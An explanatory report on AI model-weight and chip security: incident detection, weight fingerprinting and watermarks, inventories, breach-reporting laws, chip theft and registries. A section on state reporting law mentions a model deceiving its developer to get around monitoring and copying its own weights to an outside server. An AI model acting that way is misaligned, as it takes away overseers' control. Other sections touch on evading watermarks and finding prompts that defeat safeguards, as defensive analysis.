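Logs help only if someone can tell an unusual event from ordinary work. METR has published a detailed example, which involved a stolen access key for public models rather than model weights.

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a Google login. A software error turned off the login check without warning, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its access key, then used the key to consume about $600,000 of credits over the next three weeks.

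METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice sooner:

- Its own evaluations use very large amounts of computing power, and staff were used to seeing odd error messages about usage limits, many of them false.
- Its dashboard didn't show all users the requests that had run into those limits.
- The model's developer had provided the credits free of charge, so no bill arrived, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

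Developers face a similar problem with weights. If servers load a model hundreds of times a day, one more load looks normal. METR has since added spending alerts where it could and reduced the number of pointless warnings. The equivalent for weights would be an alert for each type of event, with a limit based on what that server or person normally does, because a company-wide total would be too coarse.

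Attackers also probed METR's public systems in May 2026. During the same period, a bug in METR's website, which an independent researcher reported, could have exposed unpublished data in a database. The database was supposed to contain only material about public models, but METR found that someone had accidentally included sensitive model data in it. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read any non-public data. An inventory based on what the database was supposed to contain would have been wrong, so staff who keep a list of weights also have to search machines that shouldn't contain any.

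Large numbers of alerts create another difficulty. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that an AI system monitoring its coding agents flagged around 10,000 cases a week. Other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The system looks for harmful behaviour by AI agents and isn't a dedicated alarm for stolen weights, but any alarm that goes off as often will depend on automated filtering, and a person will see only a small share of the original cases.

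### Tracing a found model to its source

If investigators find a model on a seized server and its hash matches nothing on the developer's list, they can look for traits that survive changes to the file. These include fingerprints, which the model already has from its training, and watermarks, which the developer added on purpose. Some writers use the two words interchangeably.

If investigators have both sets of weights, they can compare them directly. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that started separately should have little in common when compared weight by weight, even if they have the same design. A fine-tuned copy usually stays close to the original. A simple measure is cosine similarity:

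similarity = Σ(*aᵢ* × *bᵢ*) ÷ (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

Here *aᵢ* is a weight in the first model and *bᵢ* is the weight in the same position in the second. Identical models score 1, and unrelated random numbers score close to 0. With a million random weights centred on zero, the score would typically differ from zero by about 0.001.

Suppose a thief's fine-tuning adds random changes with an overall size equal to 10% of the original weights. The similarity would be 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995. Even changes as large as the original weights would leave a similarity of about 0.71. Real weights aren't fully random, so an examiner should also measure the similarity between models that are known to be unrelated.

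A thief can defeat a direct comparison of weights by shuffling the processing units within a layer of the model. These units have no fixed order, so if the thief adjusts their connections to match, the model gives exactly the same answers. A weight-by-weight comparison would then find almost no similarity unless the examiner first worked out which units correspond. Distillation is even harder to detect this way, because the imitation's weights needn't resemble the original's.

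Investigators often can only send questions to a suspect model, but a watermark can help them identify its origin. Before release, the developer trains the model to give particular answers to secret prompts. For example, a meaningless phrase should produce the name of a specific river. If the suspect model gives enough of these answers, it probably derives from the watermarked model.

The number of prompts determines how well this works. Suppose an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the planted answer to any one prompt, and the developer claims a match when at least five answers are correct. The table shows the chance of recognising a stolen copy after the thief's changes have erased some of the planted answers, assuming each answer is erased independently of the others.

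| Chance that each planted answer survives | Detected with 10 prompts | Detected with 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 62% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | Under 0.1% | 56% |

Using 100 prompts instead of 10 makes detection much more reliable and raises the chance of wrongly accusing the owner of an unrelated model only slightly, from about 1 in 4 trillion to about 1 in 15 million.

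These figures are calculated from assumed rates, and a capable thief could break the assumption of independence. If all the planted prompts follow the same style, the thief might find one and erase them all by training the model to ignore that style. The thief could also put a filter in front of the model that blocks strange prompts. A watermark doesn't help if the thief never lets outsiders query the model.

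The developer also can't tell from a single watermark which copy the thief took. It could put a different set of secret answers in each cloud partner's copy, and then match a stolen copy to one partner's row in the inventory. The partners' files would have different hashes, so the developer would have to record a hash and a watermark for each version.

Anthropic is working on the reverse check, which starts with an output and tests whether a specific set of weights produced it. An October 2026 update to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype. While building it, Anthropic began adding digital signatures to its internal traffic of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The signatures have caught one harmless error. The check could reveal that someone has replaced or altered the model on one of Anthropic's servers, but the company can't use it to monitor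 a stolen copy on a thief's server.

### RAND's advice to keep fewer copies

RAND's 2024 report recommended putting all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and reducing the number of people authorised to use them. The study included interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND says the experts sometimes disagreed significantly and not all of them supported every recommendation.

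Most people and programs need only a model's answers, so they can send questions to a central system through an interface that makes copying the weights difficult. If ten research teams each had their own copy, moving them to one shared service would leave the developer with nine fewer copies to watch. RAND also points out that the weights' large size makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. The model's design takes up far less space, and an engineer could remember it.

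Commercial use limits how far a developer can follow this advice. RAND assumed that customers need these models online most of the time, which makes the models difficult to isolate. A company can cut its stored copies to a handful and still need hundreds in memory to serve customers.

RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes the restrictions a developer would have to accept to protect a running model against the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the data centre into separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. It also limits connections, keeps the software fixed and allows few people to enter. RAND says such a centre can be built now with proven technology, but recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because the restrictions would not suit most customers.

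### What companies say they do

Anthropic gives one of the more detailed public accounts, with ten security controls in its February 2026 report. Several affect the number or location of copies:

- A second employee has to approve a request for access to the weights.
- Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that contain weights.
- Cloud settings stop anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's secure area.
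- Staff with special privileges in the cloud must log in again every hour.
- The systems reject requests from outside approved networks, even if the login details are genuine.

The company also limits outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic's earlier post *Activating ASL3 Protections* calls these limits preliminary and says they are among more than 100 controls.

The third control may matter most for an inventory. A list can't include a copy that nobody reported, but a setting that blocks saving to unapproved storage can prevent such copies from being made, provided the company has applied it everywhere.

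Anthropic doesn't claim that these controls would stop everyone. Its standard of protection excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, around ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". It defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. An employee with legitimate access could be one of the hardest thieves to detect from a list of copies, because they may be allowed to make copies.

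The same report includes an inventory of models, grouped by category and by the service that offers them. A separate list names 19 Claude models and model families. Neither includes the number of copies or their locations, which is understandable because publishing the locations would help thieves find the copies.

The ten controls were current as of February. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says concern about cyberattacks led to changes in the appendix on weight security. Anthropic's roadmap aims for "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical development work by 1 January 2027. The company would use AI to search these records for theft, sabotage and suspicious behaviour by insiders. That goal suggests its records were still incomplete or scattered in October 2026.

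Other developers' statements are less specific. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 post in which OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft. The post doesn't give the number of copies Microsoft had, and it is three years old, so it may not describe OpenAI's current practice. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed the EU code, so they have committed to accounting for stored copies, whatever they publish about it.

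### What outsiders have checked

These are mostly companies' own claims. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with several security standards. An audit against such a standard can show that a company has a process for controlling access, but outsiders can't conclude from a certificate that the company's list of weights is complete. No frontier developer is known to have published an independent count of its copies.

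In a report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic says it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not consider them a significant safety risk for that model but said the same standard of work would be insufficient for more capable ones. This doesn't show whether any of the errors affected its records of model weights.

Copies at cloud companies are especially hard to check. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by a critic of the company, argues that Anthropic is unlikely to have cameras or tamper-proof entry logs for all the machines that run Claude. With a senior executive's approval, the post says, a team at Amazon, Microsoft or Google could get virtually unlimited physical access to them. The author hasn't inspected the data centres and is reasoning from how such partnerships usually work, but the argument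 identifies a weakness in any inventory that relies on a partner's word. Encryption and confidential computing would make physical access less useful, but the developer would still depend on the partner for an accurate list of copies.

Anthropic promised in October 2026 to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support embedded evaluators. These are independent experts who work inside a developer and see more than ordinary outside testers do. If their access includes the key logs and the list of copies, they could check whether the two match.

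### The European duty to keep a registry

The EU code addresses copies most directly. Its security appendix sets the goal of achieving "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations" through a secure internal registry.

The code applies this to "unreleased" parameters. Security measures under the code continue until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. A model that customers can query but not download is therefore probably still unreleased, and its copies belong in the registry. For the example model, the registry would list at least the 26 copies stored at peak use. It is less clear whether the 600 sets in memory count, because the code deals with temporary storage separately.

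Signing is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) explains that the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic and Mistral are among the other signatories, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with the AI Act if its model is covered, but it can use other methods.

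Even a signatory may replace a registry with another measure that achieves the same goal, but it must justify the choice to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It must still account for stored copies in some way.

The AI Office receives a Model Report but does not routinely receive the registry. The report describes all the security measures and explains how they protect against the attackers the developer has in mind. The code describes one such attacker as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The AI Office can also ask for evidence that the developer is following the code. An official might therefore read that a registry exists and ask for proof without ever seeing a list of machines.

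The security commitment covers the model's whole life, including training, but the Model Report is not due until the model goes on the market, and the AI Office can allow a short delay after that. A developer may therefore need to keep a registry for months before it has to describe it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. The checkpoints of such a model could be very valuable to a thief, yet its Model Report would not be due until it went on the market.

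Other rules call for less detail about copies. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. According to a summary in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, it covers the protection and monitoring of AI assets, documentation, and secure disposal of data at the end of a system's life. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but not where the copies are. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says that the company published a compliance framework in December 2025 that covers how it protects weights.

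### The US control that BIS removed

US export law briefly had a classification specifically for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, a cluster of 30,000 H100s would need roughly 14 weeks to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The rule was therefore aimed at very large models and did not cover the weights of smaller ones, even if they were just as capable.

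A company would have needed a licence to send covered weights to another country, unless an exception applied, such as the one for certain companies from the United States and its close allies. Copying a file to a foreign data centre counts as an export, even if the original stays at home. To comply, a developer would have had to know which country each copy was in and who controlled it. A licence application would have given BIS some of those details, but not how many copies the recipient later stored.

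The rule also covered some weights produced abroad, under what Holland & Knight identifies as section 734.9(l) of the export regulations. Such provisions extend US law to foreign products made with American technology. Without one, a company could have avoided the control by training its model in another country.

BIS never enforced 4E091, and the November 2026 rule removed it along with the section on foreign-made weights, as Holland & Knight reports. A compliance guide that still has developers check their models against 4E091 is out of date.

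### What public registries list

Public registries of AI models serve a different purpose from developers' own inventories of weights. Under China's algorithm filing system, which the Cyberspace Administration of China runs, providers submit their name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Officials can use the filing to find out which company is responsible for a service and what the service does, but it does not list the servers or drives that hold the weights.

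If someone found an unfamiliar model online, an official could use a registry of that kind to check whether the company offering it had filed anything. The registry would not show whether the company had trained the model or stolen it. It also would not record the number of copies, so the example model's entry would be the same at peak use, with 626 copies, as in retirement, with two.

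## What happens after a theft: reports, tracing and recovery

Several laws set deadlines for reporting stolen model weights, but the US state laws among them generally apply only if the theft has led to a death or injury. No general US law requires companies to report stolen AI chips, even though chips are much easier to recover than weights.

### Who must report stolen weights

The table compares the EU's code of practice, three US state laws and the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies. The EU row follows the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the California row follows the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The row for New York's RAISE Act follows the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026), which the governor signed on 27 March 2026.

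The Illinois row uses the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed Act kept the 72-hour deadline, and McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* confirms that it kept the injury condition.

| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Applies if nobody is hurt? |
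|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The developer knows or reasonably suspects a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days after becoming aware | Probably |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Exfiltration results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | Generally no |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California | 72 hours after establishing the incident or having good reason to believe in it | Generally no |
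| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Same as California | 72 hours after having good reason to believe in it | Generally no |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Investors, through a public filing | A public company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | 4 business days after that decision | Yes, if material |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three state laws also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

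The state reporting duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cloud company that only hosts such a model doesn't have to report the theft of its copy under these laws, so the developer needs a contract that requires the host to tell it promptly about any theft.

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. But Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because the Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI.

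### Why most thefts need no report to a state

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words. The definition includes accessing, modifying or exfiltrating a model's weights without authorisation, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copies a model and uses it quietly, the developer generally has no duty to tell any of the three states.

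An injury may occur months after the theft, and the developer may never learn that the stolen copy contributed to it. The state then hears about the theft too late to help contain it, or not at all.

The same definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A report might therefore be required before anyone is hurt if a model copies its own weights to an outside server, but not if a person steals the same file.

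New York's original law was broader than California's. National Law Review lists the theft, accidental release and escape of weights among its reportable incidents. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, an incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but didn't have to have caused any. The March 2026 amendments brought New York's definition into line with California's, so a compliance guide from before then may wrongly list a theft in which nobody was hurt as reportable.

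The state reports also contain little that would help anyone look for a stolen model. They give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. They don't have to include which checkpoint was stolen or where the copy went.

### How far the European duty reaches

The EU code requires developers to report exfiltration whether or not it causes injury. Its definition of exfiltration covers unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as well as their transfer, whether by a person or by the model itself. A developer could therefore have to report an intruder who opened a weights file, even without proof that a copy was taken.

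The code's five-day deadline applies when the "involvement of their model" led to the breach. This seems to cover stolen models, since the code explicitly mentions theft by an unauthorised actor, though a developer might claim that a stolen model wasn't involved in that sense.

The other, more serious difficulty is that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results, such as a death, the disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and the Act's definitions take priority over the code's. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. A cautious signatory would report every exfiltration within five days, and the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

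The first report must describe the chain of events, the model involved, the harm and the developer's response. If some of this is unknown, the developer has to say so. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has corrected the harm "if possible" and dealt with the remaining risks, so the developer can close the case while the stolen copy is still in use. It must keep the documents for at least five years.

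### What investors learn

The SEC's deadline begins when a company decides that an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. According to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to the form, the company must make this decision "without unreasonable delay", but can still make it days or weeks after discovering the incident. The SEC can also allow a delay if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

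Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* says the SEC filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends 2025 Update on Corporate Reporting Practices*, the filing also covers stolen data, and the company has to amend it when missing information becomes available. A privately held developer doesn't have to file, and a very large company might not have to either if it decides that the loss of one model isn't material.

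This duty may not last. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) collects responses to a petition to rescind Item 1.05, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a wider effort to cut back disclosure, with some final rules expected in early 2027.

Suppose a listed developer that has signed the EU code discovers in January 2027 that someone has copied its model, but nobody has been hurt yet.

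| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Friday 15 January | The developer discovers the exfiltration |
| Wednesday 20 January | First report to the AI Office is due |
| Friday 22 January | The developer decides that the loss is material |
| Thursday 28 January | SEC filing is due |
| Wednesday 17 February | First update to the AI Office is due |
| Tuesday 1 June | The developer learns that the stolen copy contributed to an injury |
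| Friday 4 June | Reports to New York and Illinois are due |
| Wednesday 16 June | Report to California is due |

California would receive its report five months after the discovery. The developer could tell all three states in January, but it would be doing so voluntarily.

### No general duty to report stolen chips

A US company whose AI chips disappear from a warehouse can usually choose whether to call the police, whereas US gun dealers must report a stolen firearm within 48 hours. The chip owner's insurance policy or loan agreement may require prompt notice of the loss, and an export licence can also carry reporting conditions. The SEC's requirement to disclose cybersecurity incidents probably doesn't apply to physical thefts such as a truck hijacking.

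An exporter that learns its chips have been diverted can disclose this to BIS, which may then reduce the penalty for any violation by the exporter itself. The pending Chip Security Act would require exporters to report diversion.

Companies may keep a theft quiet because a public report can worry customers, raise insurance costs or reveal weak security. Silence helps the thief, though, because a buyer who checks a stolen chip's serial number with the manufacturer will find no record of the theft.

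### Recovering a stolen server

The data centre in the earlier example should have had 552 chips, but its staff found only 544. They suspect that someone has stolen an eight-chip server.

| Step | Record it uses | What goes wrong without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the loss | Status, last confirmed date and delivery papers | Staff search for a server that is away for repair, or assume that a stolen one is |
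| List the serial numbers | Packing list and the server maker's build record | Police have only a description that fits thousands of machines |
| Alert police, customs and the manufacturer | Serial numbers, weight, value and last known location | Each organisation searches for something different |
| Refuse warranty, repair and software support | The manufacturer's list of stolen serial numbers | The thief's customer gets normal service |
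| Trace the buyers | Invoices, sales listings, payments and service requests | The search ends at the first reseller |
| Seize and identify the server | Serial numbers, attestation key and proof of ownership | Police can't show that the server is the missing one |

The list should include the serial numbers of the eight chips as well as the server's, because a thief can move the chips to another chassis. A record with only the server's number would then identify only the empty server. In the United States, police can enter stolen goods in a national FBI database, but most articles need a unique serial number.

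Customs officers can't search export filings by serial number, so they also need other details to find stolen hardware. They can look for shipments with the right weight and a suspicious description or route, then open the crate and read the serial numbers. For example, a crated DGX B300 weighs over 200 kg, which would be odd for a shipment declared as a box of cables worth $5,000.

The manufacturer can help by refusing service for stolen products. In October 2021, thieves took a shipment of gaming cards for EVGA, a graphics-card company, from a truck in California. EVGA announced that it would not register the stolen cards or honour their warranties, and told buyers that any card they could register wasn't part of the theft. To do this, the company needed the serial numbers of the missing cards.

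Refusing to service diverted chips can be a legal duty. US export regulations forbid anyone to sell, store, transport or service an item they know was exported unlawfully. Nvidia has also said it supports only authorised products.

This makes stolen and smuggled chips less useful, but not worthless. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen repaired banned Nvidia chips, and that one handled up to 500 a month. The buyer of a smuggled server can also use copies of software that Nvidia has already published.

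Who gets a recovered chip depends on whether it was stolen or diverted. Under US law, a thief generally can't pass on ownership, so the original owner, or an insurer that has paid the claim, can usually take a stolen server back even from a buyer who didn't know it was stolen. The seller of a diverted server has been paid and no longer owns it, but the government may confiscate it in a smuggling case. If the server is already in Shenzhen, US police can't seize it themselves and depend on Chinese authorities, who have little reason to enforce US export controls.

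### A lost truck and Operation Gatekeeper

Police received the report of an $11.4 million theft of Nvidia hardware in Oakland 15 days after a fake transport company collected the load. The delay left time to sell the hardware overseas, and investigators lost the truck's trail.

The handover at the warehouse can look normal in a theft of this kind, because someone arrives with a truck and signs for the goods. The first sign of the theft in the records may be a shipment that doesn't arrive. Shipping records should therefore include an expected arrival time, and if the truck is late, someone should call the driver and the customer within hours.

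The US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a diversion case, on 8 December 2025, after Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going, and the company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

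Prosecutors charged two other businessmen. They allege that the network bought chips through intermediaries, supposedly for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with ones for SANDKYAN, which investigators believe was a fake company. The shipping papers described the contents as generic computer parts.

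This scheme exploited the reporting gap for sales inside the United States. The seller's records could show a genuine American buyer, and the false entries about the goods and their destination came later. Prosecutors say one of the accused also discussed a cover story to get detained chips released. Officials could test such a story by asking the supposed customer for its order and comparing the chips' serial numbers with the seller's packing list.

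The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, equal to about a third of the $160 million. Because the seizure figure includes cash, it doesn't show how many chips officials recovered. The evidence in the announcement was mainly false papers, changed labels and payments. Investigators can apparently break up a smuggling network without a register of every chip, although serial numbers would make it easier to tell which chips are still missing.

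### Disabling chips from a distance

If police can't reach a stolen chip, the manufacturer could in theory stop it from working. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster wanted rules to keep AI chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. The Chip Security Act, which he later co-sponsored, deals with location and reporting instead.

The simplest design is a kill switch, in which the manufacturer sends a signed command and the chip shuts down. A smuggler can defeat it by keeping the chip offline so the command never arrives.

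RAND researchers described an alternative in 2024 called offline licensing. It works without a command:

1. An authority issues a signed licence for one particular chip and a fixed amount of computing.
2. The chip checks the signature and counts the work it does.
3. When it has used up the allowance, it stops or slows down until it receives another licence.
4. If the owner reports the chip stolen, the authority issues no more licences for it.

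If each licence allowed 30 days of continuous work, a chip stolen at a random point in that period would have 15 days left on average. The allowance wouldn't run down while the chip was in a crate, so the buyer would still get them. A one-day licence would reduce the average to half a day, but a fault in the licensing system could then stop every lawful chip within a day.

Experience with mobile phones supports the case for disabling stolen chips. After Apple introduced a feature in 2013 that lets owners lock stolen iPhones, officials reported that iPhone thefts fell by about 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York over the following year, though other changes may have contributed. Criminal buyers of AI chips also have far more money to spend on defeating a lock than buyers of stolen phones.

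Nvidia opposes kill switches. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in 2025 that they create a single point of failure that hackers or hostile governments could exploit. An attacker who took over the disabling system might shut down thousands of chips in lawful use at once, including some that hospitals or power companies depend on. Reber distinguished kill switches from tools for locating or wiping a phone, which the phone's owner controls.

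A mistaken theft report could do the same damage on a smaller scale. If a typing error put the wrong serial number on the stolen list, an innocent data centre would lose a working chip. The authority would need a way to confirm reports and a fast appeals process, and both would require accurate ownership records.

Letting data centres hold the keys that lock their own chips, as phone owners do with their phones, would answer some of these objections. This would help against a warehouse thief but do almost nothing about diversion, because the smuggler is often the buyer and would hold the key. Foreign customers are likely to object most to a lock that works against smugglers, since it lets an American company or agency switch off their equipment.

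### Responding to stolen weights

Police can recover a stolen server by seizing it, but if they seize a drive with stolen weights, the thief may still have other copies, and nobody can confirm how many. Records of weights are therefore mainly useful for limiting the damage and working out how serious it is.

Suppose a developer finds that 1.2 terabytes of data left its network without approval. Its staff first need to close the route by isolating the machines and accounts involved. They should save the logs and the contents of memory before shutting anything down, because a restart can erase evidence of what the intruder did. Without a list of where the model's weights are stored, they might isolate one server and leave a second copy open to the same attack.

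Next, they change the encryption keys and the passwords of people and programs that could reach the weights. This protects the copies that are still secure, but not files the thief has already decrypted. The old key will still open any encrypted files the thief copied earlier.

The developer then has to work out which version of the model was stolen. The amount of data copied limits the possibilities. For example, 1.2 terabytes is enough for one complete set of a one-terabyte model's weights, or for two compressed versions of half a terabyte each. Access logs can narrow this down further. If the stolen account had read only an early checkpoint, the thief probably has a weaker model than the one on sale, but perhaps also one without safety training. If the logs are missing, the developer has to assume that the thief took the most dangerous version they could have accessed.

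The developer can warn the police, security agencies and its cloud partners even if no law requires a report. The most helpful warning would state which version of the model was stolen, what it can do and what hardware it needs. A single server can be enough to run the model, so watching for purchases of thousands of chips would miss the likely user.

If copies of stolen weights appear online, the developer can ask hosts to remove them. Hosts can block exact copies by their hash, but the developer may need a fingerprint or watermark to identify altered ones. The developer also needs a legal basis for the request, usually copyright, and courts have yet to settle whether copyright protects model weights.

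While these requests are under way, the developer should plan as if others already have the model. The right precautions depend on what the stolen version can do. If it is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find them first and tell the companies that need to fix them. If it can help with biological weapons, the developer can warn public health agencies and companies that make DNA to order.

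The theft may also put the developer's public service at greater risk. A thief can examine the stolen weights to find prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then use the same prompts on the service. Changing passwords doesn't prevent this, so the developer may have to strengthen the filters around the service or replace the model sooner than planned.

### What removal achieved for LLaMA and Mistral

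Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent can also supply it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

The four models had about 117 billion parameters in total, stored in two bytes each, or roughly 235 gigabytes. Someone with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could download them all in a little over five hours.

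Later in March, Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub about a project that helped people download the files. GitHub removed the project, but the torrent kept working and the model continued to spread. A programmer had already published software that could run the smaller models on an ordinary laptop.

Two US senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 to ask how it had assessed the risk of misuse before releasing LLaMA. In July, Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The leaked models lost much of their value because a better one was freely available, not because of removal requests.

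In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a compressed model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and people who tested it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it.

He described the file as a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built from Llama 2. On the Hugging Face page, he suggested that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit, and he left the files up. Users had already begun converting them into other formats. Because Mistral knew which version had leaked, it could tell customers that the loss was limited to an older model and that the company had made progress since.

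## Whether a complete register is needed before theft can be detected or answered

Prosecutors charged the Operation Gatekeeper network without a list of every AI chip, but some researchers recommend a complete register. Investigators can trace a chip only through companies that keep the necessary records, and smugglers can choose companies that don't.

### What a complete register would contain

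A complete register would require chip designers to enter each chip's serial number when it left the factory, and sellers and buyers to report every later transfer. Owners of older chips would have to declare them in a one-off census.

Yonadav Shavit described much of this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). He wanted governments to be able to verify limits on large training runs, which would require monitoring the supply chain closely enough that nobody could gather a large number of untracked chips. The same year, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald recommended a chip registry in a working paper on smuggling for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank.

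*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how officials could build such a record. They would first locate the chips, through owners' reports and inspections or by watching the factories, and then use cameras or security features on the chips to make sure they were not moved. It favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect.

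A register can be useful for checking training limits even if it has errors that would matter to a theft victim. Officials enforcing such a limit could probably ignore a few stray servers, although several sites with around 5,000 chips each might train a large model together, according to the same survey. The owner of a stolen server needs its serial number, which a register with only the total for each site wouldn't provide.

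Completeness matters most when police find a chip that isn't registered to the company holding it. Suppose 2% of the servers they examine are smuggled, and no smuggled server is registered to its actual holder. The table shows the probability that a server without a matching entry is smuggled.

| Share of lawful servers with a correct entry | Chance that a server without one is smuggled |
|---|---|
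| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% |

If only half of lawful servers are registered, a missing entry is almost no evidence of theft, but if 99% are registered, it is a good reason to hold the server and question its owner.

Officials could also use a register to add up a buyer's purchases from different sellers. If a buyer orders seven servers from each of ten dealers, each dealer sees only a small order, but an official with all the reports would see an order for 70. Worldwide coverage would make it harder for smugglers to move their business to a country with looser rules. The licence requirement of November 2026 names only five countries, so a broker could avoid it by opening an office in another country.

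### What proponents say about feasibility and cost

Convergence Analysis, a research group, assessed a US chip register before the November 2024 presidential election. It expected registration at manufacture to be fairly easy to enforce, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips and officials would have to work with only two or three companies.

Requiring reports of later transfers would be harder. Convergence found precedents for making American organisations report transfers of military goods, but none for transfers between two foreign organisations. To cover those, BIS would need a drastic expansion of the rules that extend US law to foreign products made with American technology. Convergence expected allies to object to the increase in American power and surveillance.

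BIS has since moved partly in this direction with the November 2026 rule, which can require a US licence for a transfer between two Malaysian companies.

Convergence also predicted that a register enforced worldwide would reduce smuggling immediately. No government has created one, so nobody has tested the prediction. Convergence noted that a president could order a register but would usually need Congress to fund it.

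Maintaining the register's entries would probably cost little compared with the chips. At an assumed $10 per chip per year, a register of one million chips would cost $10 million a year. Inspecting the existing stock would take more work. At five minutes per chip, a census of one million chips would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 42 inspectors, before travel. A large government could afford this, but the inspectors would also need permission to enter data centres in many countries, which is likely to be politically difficult, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

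Nobody in China is likely to declare a smuggled chip, so even a careful census would miss most of those already there. This gap would gradually matter less as new chips were added. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year and the register included every new chip, chips made before the register began would provide at most one-eighth of the total after three years, though they could still run stolen models.

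### If someone steals or misuses the list

Cargo thieves already use stolen manifests to choose targets. A central list with the address of every large group of chips would be far more useful to them, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to find a rival's most important data centres.

Governments sometimes lose control of such lists. In 2022, California's justice department accidentally exposed personal details of about 192,000 applicants for concealed-carry permits through a website meant to publish firearms statistics.

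The government that keeps a register might also misuse it. Convergence considers it an advantage that the United States could use a register to monitor the computing power of important organisations and might later limit it. A foreign cloud company could see this as a reason not to cooperate.

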